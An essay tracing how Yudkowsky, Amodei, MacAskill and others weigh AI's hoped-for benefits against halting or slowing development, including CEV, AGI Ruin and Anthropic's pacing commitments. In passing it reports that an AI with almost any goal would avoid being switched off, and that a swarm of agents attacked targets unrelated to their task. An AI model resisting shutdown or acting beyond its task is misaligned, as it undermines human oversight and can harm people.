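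In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note about a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of settling conflicts between extrapolated wishes. The method starts negotiations from a lottery in which anyone might become dictator. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good. The lottery then gives the others a 99% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 1% chance of one worth −100, an average of −0.01. Since that is below zero, they would do better to give up the entire future in return for being left alone.

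Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery. He added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways", even if they had a long time to think. Baseline humans are people without enhanced intelligence, so he left open that enhanced humans might manage it.

### Lower ambitions for the first AI

Yudkowsky of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) first published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone, in 2022. He considered two ways to prevent this. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, as in CEV, so that nobody needs to be able to stop it. He thought this goal far too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. The other is to build an AI that does not share all our values but lets people correct it or switch it off. He thought this somewhat less hopeless but still unworkable,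 because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

In 2001 he had imagined the first AI offering everyone immortality and a share of the Solar System. By 2022 he was asking for much less. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out one enormous task, preventing anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, though he called this a mild overestimate of what would be necessary and said he did not advocate it. So he already wanted other projects stopped in 2022, and he wanted the first AI used to stop them.

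Yudkowsky did not think that simply deciding to refrain would be enough. He expected that two years after the leading project could destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up as chips and algorithms improved. The only exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

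He also said the problem was solvable in principle. He thought people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work. Without the textbook, they might discover those ideas in a century of unlimited attempts, but he expected the first serious mistake to kill everyone. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to want more than six extra months.

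### Which belief changed?

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training large AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, repeated the call in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), a book for general readers. They warned that the race to build superhuman AI will end humanity unless people change course. A complete halt, which he had mentioned in 2022 as an exception, was now his main proposal.

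Yudkowsky's opinion of the goal does not seem to have changed. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's website, he and Soares say they would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". They also say they dream of wonderful transhumanist futures, but that people who rush to get the benefits will get none. Writers who want to stop AI have a reason to reassure readers that they do not hate technology, but Yudkowsky's statement agrees with what he had been writing since 2000.

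He became far more pessimistic about the odds. In 2001 he had expected Friendliness to be a small part of the programming, but by 2022 he thought researchers were not on course for even a significant chance that anyone would survive.

It is harder to tell whether he also came to think a ban more feasible. A higher risk from going ahead could justify attempting a ban even if it were no more feasible. In his 2001 example, an attempt to remove all risk had a 5% chance of success, and it was a bad choice because the alternative carried only a 20% risk. Now suppose that going ahead carries a 95% risk and that a failed ban would raise this to 99%. Attempting a ban with the same 5% chance of success gives a total risk of about 94% (95% of 99%), which is slightly better than going ahead, because there is much less to lose by trying.

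Enforcement may have come to look easier too, since the leading models of 2023 needed thousands of specialised chips in large data centres.

Yudkowsky proposes halting AI development rather than giving it up forever, since he would regret it if humanity never built greater minds. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, but pause other advanced AI development only until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's hopes would have reservations about the permanent ban, but might support the bill anyway, because a later Congress could repeal it, while extinction would be irreversible.

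### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also expects extraordinary benefits, but he wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He described the benefits in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). In January 2026 he published a sequel about the dangers to jar people and provoke a public debate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

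In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argued that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. By September 2026, he had decided that the pace was too fast, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed when, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task.

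Amodei thought that earlier proposals for a pause, such as those of 2023, had made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could teach researchers much more. If slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for alignment research, better monitoring and containment, studying what happens inside models, and improving tests, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

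This is a reasonable argument for saving some of the delay until researchers have capable models to study. But Amodei also wanted the public to have more time to deliberate about how to use AI, and people could have started deliberating in 2023 without better models.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also objected to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the choices of builders and governments can make the risk very small.

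Yudkowsky could agree that people can improve the odds, since that is the purpose of a halt. He and Amodei disagree about how long this takes and whether companies can do it while they keep building more capable systems.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, took a position closer to Yudkowsky's in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so a domestic slowdown will probably not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

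Anthropic's own first steps were much shorter than a year or two. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Six such waits would total 84 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalled comparing Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have said 85. Amodei had described the waiting period as an experiment and a first small step, but Häggström wants AI development to stop.

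### The positive aim returns

In *Positive Visions for AI*, Rudolf and Florence claim that descriptions of AI's benefits became less ambitious as AI itself came closer, though this is an impression they don't measure. They suggest this happened because people who expected extinction concentrated on preventing it, people in policy did not want to look strange, and recent progress drew researchers towards practical work on existing systems. Yudkowsky may also have contributed, since he had been telling people since 2004 to stop planning the victory party.

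Rudolf and Florence want people to have a good future to aim for. They worry that a constant focus on disaster could help cause one, partly because AI systems learn how AIs behave from what people write about AI. Much of the future they describe is closer to ordinary life than Yudkowsky's was. AI would handle paperwork, tutor children and negotiate between countries close to war. To suggest what people might do without jobs, they point to the French bourgeoisie, Victorian high society and the Burning Man festival. The first two are weak evidence of how a whole society would live at leisure, because servants did much of the work, though in this future machines would do it.

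They are most impatient about death. They write that more than 50 million people a year die against their will, and that medicine should advance "as fast as possible" to the point where it can prevent this. If AI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, a two-year halt would lead to about 100 million deaths. But with about eight billion people alive, the halt would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by 1.25 percentage points. If two years would reduce the risk greatly, as Amodei believes, the halt would be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Rudolf and Florence also take the danger seriously, and advise great caution about using AI to improve itself.

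In *Positive Alignment*, published in May 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues, including researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the positive aim a more technical form. They call most existing safety work "negative alignment" because it tries to prevent harm, and compare it to psychology before researchers began to study happiness as well as illness. They think a system could avoid harm this way without doing any good. They want developers to add the goal of helping people flourish, which they expect would prevent some harms too.

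Laukkonen and colleagues would let living people choose, rather than rely, as CEV does, on the predicted wishes of an improved humanity. Different people could choose different systems. They want many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution or theory governs everyone. They would also rely on research into how people's lives are going, including their health, relationships and sense of purpose.

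Their goal does not require a superintelligence. Developers could pursue much of it by changing the data, training and testing of the models they already have, so the goal is compatible with a halt that forbids only more capable models. The more benefit existing AI can provide, the weaker the claim that only a superintelligence can bring about a much better future.

### Surviving and doing well

The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, also argued in *Better Futures* (2025) that people should aim for more than survival. In one of his examples, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but a surviving humanity achieves only 10% of the value of the best possible future. If the best future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.08. People could improve on this in two ways:

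| Change | New expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all risk of extinction | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Make the future after survival as good as possible | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The second change is worth 36 times as much as the first. Making both changes would gain 0.92, because the very good future would then be certain.

Whether these numbers support haste or delay depends on what would happen during the delay. They may seem to favour haste because they make the risk of extinction look minor, but building AI sooner would not by itself raise the 10%. If a halt gave people time to work out how to share power or treat new kinds of minds, and this raised the 10% to 12.5%, the halt would be worth as much as removing all risk of extinction. If the halt instead let a repressive government take the lead and the 10% fell to 5%, it would lose half of the expected value. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states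 is partly a fear of this kind of loss.

It also depends on a demanding standard, by which a world where everyone is healthy, free and content might be mostly a failure because it achieves only a tenth of the best possible value. Many of its inhabitants would not see it that way. Yudkowsky's readers disagreed so much about fun theory that people may not agree on what such a world is missing.

### Does hope weaken the resolve to stop?

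A person can, without contradiction, hope for everything Yudkowsky hoped for and still support a halt to AI development. In practice, the hope might make people less willing to start a halt and quicker to end it.

The promised benefits can make people less careful about the odds that AI will turn out well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In its essay, Microsoft AI likewise describes AI as the path to better healthcare and higher living standards, and says that without it the gains of the coming decades "look much harder to come by", before asking how anyone will contain a superintelligence. Some people go further and argue for making climate change worse in the short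 term to build a superintelligence that will solve it. The philosophical chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) finds too little reason to believe that a machine able to solve such problems is close enough to justify this.

People who hope for AI's benefits can also confuse halting its development with giving it up permanently. Amodei lists those benefits as a reason not to pause, although a pause would only postpone most of them.

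The temptation would continue after a halt began, because somebody would have to decide when it was safe to resume. People who long for the benefits would look for signs that it was safe, and so would a company's investors. Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be safe depends on what the company is willing to believe. This is a reason to give the decision to somebody else, or to agree on the conditions in advance.

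A company could show the same reluctance for the sake of money, without any hope of utopia. Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions, and said its lobbying was consistent with a company that wants to race with as little democratic oversight as possible. If he is right, the lobbying reveals little about Amodei's hopes, because a company that expected only profits might have lobbied the same way.

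Yudkowsky and Soares show that hope does not always have this effect. Their visions of the future are among the most ambitious in the debate, yet they want one of the strictest halts because they think going ahead now would destroy what they hope for. Their readers may draw a different conclusion. According to Rudolf and Florence, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky got him interested in AI.
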